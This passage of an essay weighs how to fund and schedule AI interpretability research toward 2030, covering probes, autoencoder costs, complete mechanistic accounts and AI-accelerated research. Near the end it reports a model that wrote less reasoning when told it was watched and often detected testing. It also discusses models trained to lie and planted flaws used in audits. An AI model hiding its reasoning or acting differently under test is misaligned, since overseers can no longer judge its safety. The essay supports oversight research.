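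The Russian replies that Anthropic traced to its training data come closer to one. But they were more an odd habit than a danger, and the evidence comes from Anthropic, which built both the model and the tool.

Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would for now rely on large teams of people and AIs attacking the model. He would invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. This is a better argument for a programme than the hope of a perfect lie detector, because even an imperfect check is useful to developers if it fails for different reasons than their other checks.

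### The case for a near-complete account

A complete account of a model would address the critics' objections better than any detection rate could. If researchers could explain every step that leads to an output, they would find any deceptive computation among those steps. Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, defends this ambitious aim.

Potts gives reasons to think it is possible. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. He is also wary of dismissing a whole field, because people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He expects deep causal theories to lead to practical improvements. For example, researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found better ways to do it, which helped make today's very long inputs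 possible.

*On Optimism for Interpretability*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes what else such understanding might allow. Goodfire wants researchers to be able to remove a faulty mechanism from a trained model and control which mechanisms form during training. It also expects them to make scientific discoveries by studying what models have learned. A probe can detect that something is wrong, but it can't do much of this.

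The argument against the ambitious aim is mostly about scale. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts. It had also traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and expected each model to contain millions.

Covering the rest could take more compute than training the model. For the hypothetical model with 100 layers, training autoencoders with a million dictionary items per layer would take about 2 × 10²³ operations. With a billion items per layer and the same amount of text, it would take a thousand times as many, about 2 × 10²⁶. That is roughly three times Epoch's speculative estimate for training GPT-5, and would cost about $400 million at the prices assumed earlier. Better methods might avoid some of this computation,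 but researchers would still have only a list of concepts, without knowing how the model combines them.

Small errors also add up when an explanation has many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all the steps in a 100-step explanation will be right only 37% of the time.

Nanda once shared the ambitious aim, but he has become more pessimistic about it since mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, his profile at the research training programme MATS. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarises him as warning that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda lost confidence while the field was expanding, by Wiblin's estimate from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

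To show that they understand a frontier model, researchers would have to predict its outputs from their written account of how it works, without running it. Outsiders would choose the inputs, including rare ones, and would also ask the researchers to predict the effect of changing a particular part of the model. Deleting everything the account leaves unexplained should hardly affect the model's performance. A more realistic result for 2030 would be to pass this test on a small language model, or on one narrow ability of a large one, which would at least show whether the approach can scale.

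The two camps disagree more about how to divide the money than about how to do research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows curiosity-driven work if researchers set a time limit and validate their findings on a proxy task. Ambitious researchers could accept that condition, since a theory of how a model works should help them find a planted flaw. A programme with a 2030 deadline should probably spend most of its money on tests and simple tools. It should still protect a smaller budget for the ambitious work, because a good theory might take more than four years and would be worth having even after 2030.

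### New models every few months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had reached Opus 5.5 by September, with 4.7 and 4.8 among the versions in between. Each release may require new probes, new dictionaries and new checks. If a model is in use for $R$ months and its tools take $T$ months to rebuild and test, they cover this share of its life:

$$1 - \frac{T}{R}$$

If a model is in use for four months, tools that take one month to prepare are available for 75% of that time. Tools that take three months are available for 25%, and tools that take longer than four months are never ready in time. This favours probes, which take little compute to retrain, over natural-language autoencoders, and both over anything close to a complete account of the model.

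A developer can close the gap by starting work on earlier checkpoints or by delaying the release. If a new model is only a further-trained version of an old one, the old probes sometimes still work and may need only a new test. Frequent releases also help with planning, because each new model is another chance to check a size law.

### AI that does the research

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside group had found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. AI agents can also speed up interpretability research, but perhaps by less.

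Suppose that 70% of the work on an interpretability tool is coding and running experiments, and 30% is people checking whether the findings are true. If agents do the first part ten times as fast and people still do the rest, the project takes 37% of the original time, which makes it about 2.7 times as fast. Now suppose that people do only 10% of the work on a project to improve a model's abilities, because benchmarks check most of the results. The same agents would make that project about 5.3 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but agents probably will speed up work on abilities more than interpretability, because researchers can score a model's coding ability automatically and can't yet do the same for an account of its intentions. Test cases with known answers would reduce the checking that people have to do, and so help interpretability keep up.

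Faster AI progress could also make 2030 too late. Amodei thought in 2025 that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and described interpretability as in a race with them. If such systems arrive in 2028, tools that become reliable in 2030 won't help anyone decide whether to deploy the early ones. A programme should therefore publish usable results every year.

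### Less to read in a model's written reasoning

Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how this check weakened with OpenAI's Astra model in 2026. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less. Around half the time, Astra could also detect that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests became weaker evidence that it was safe. By Rodriguez's account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

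This makes reading activations more valuable, because a model that writes less still has to compute its answer. Companies may also spend more on interpretability as a result.

But it makes the research harder. Cooney and colleagues relied on written reasoning both to identify the models they had trained to lie and to check what those models believed. If future models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will lose one of their best ways to check whether a probe is right. A programme would do well to collect test cases from current models while their reasoning is fairly easy to read.

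### How much a slowdown would help

Amodei proposed in November that legislation should include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety work.

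The two are partly discussing different goals. An extra year or two would probably help most with finding unknown flaws. In that time, a programme could build the 90 or so planted flaws that a convincing test needs, negotiate access, and complete a round of audits before the next generation of models. Misuse probes don't need the delay, since companies already use them. Lifland's longer timescale seems more realistic for a near-complete account, because researchers haven't yet agreed on what it would contain.
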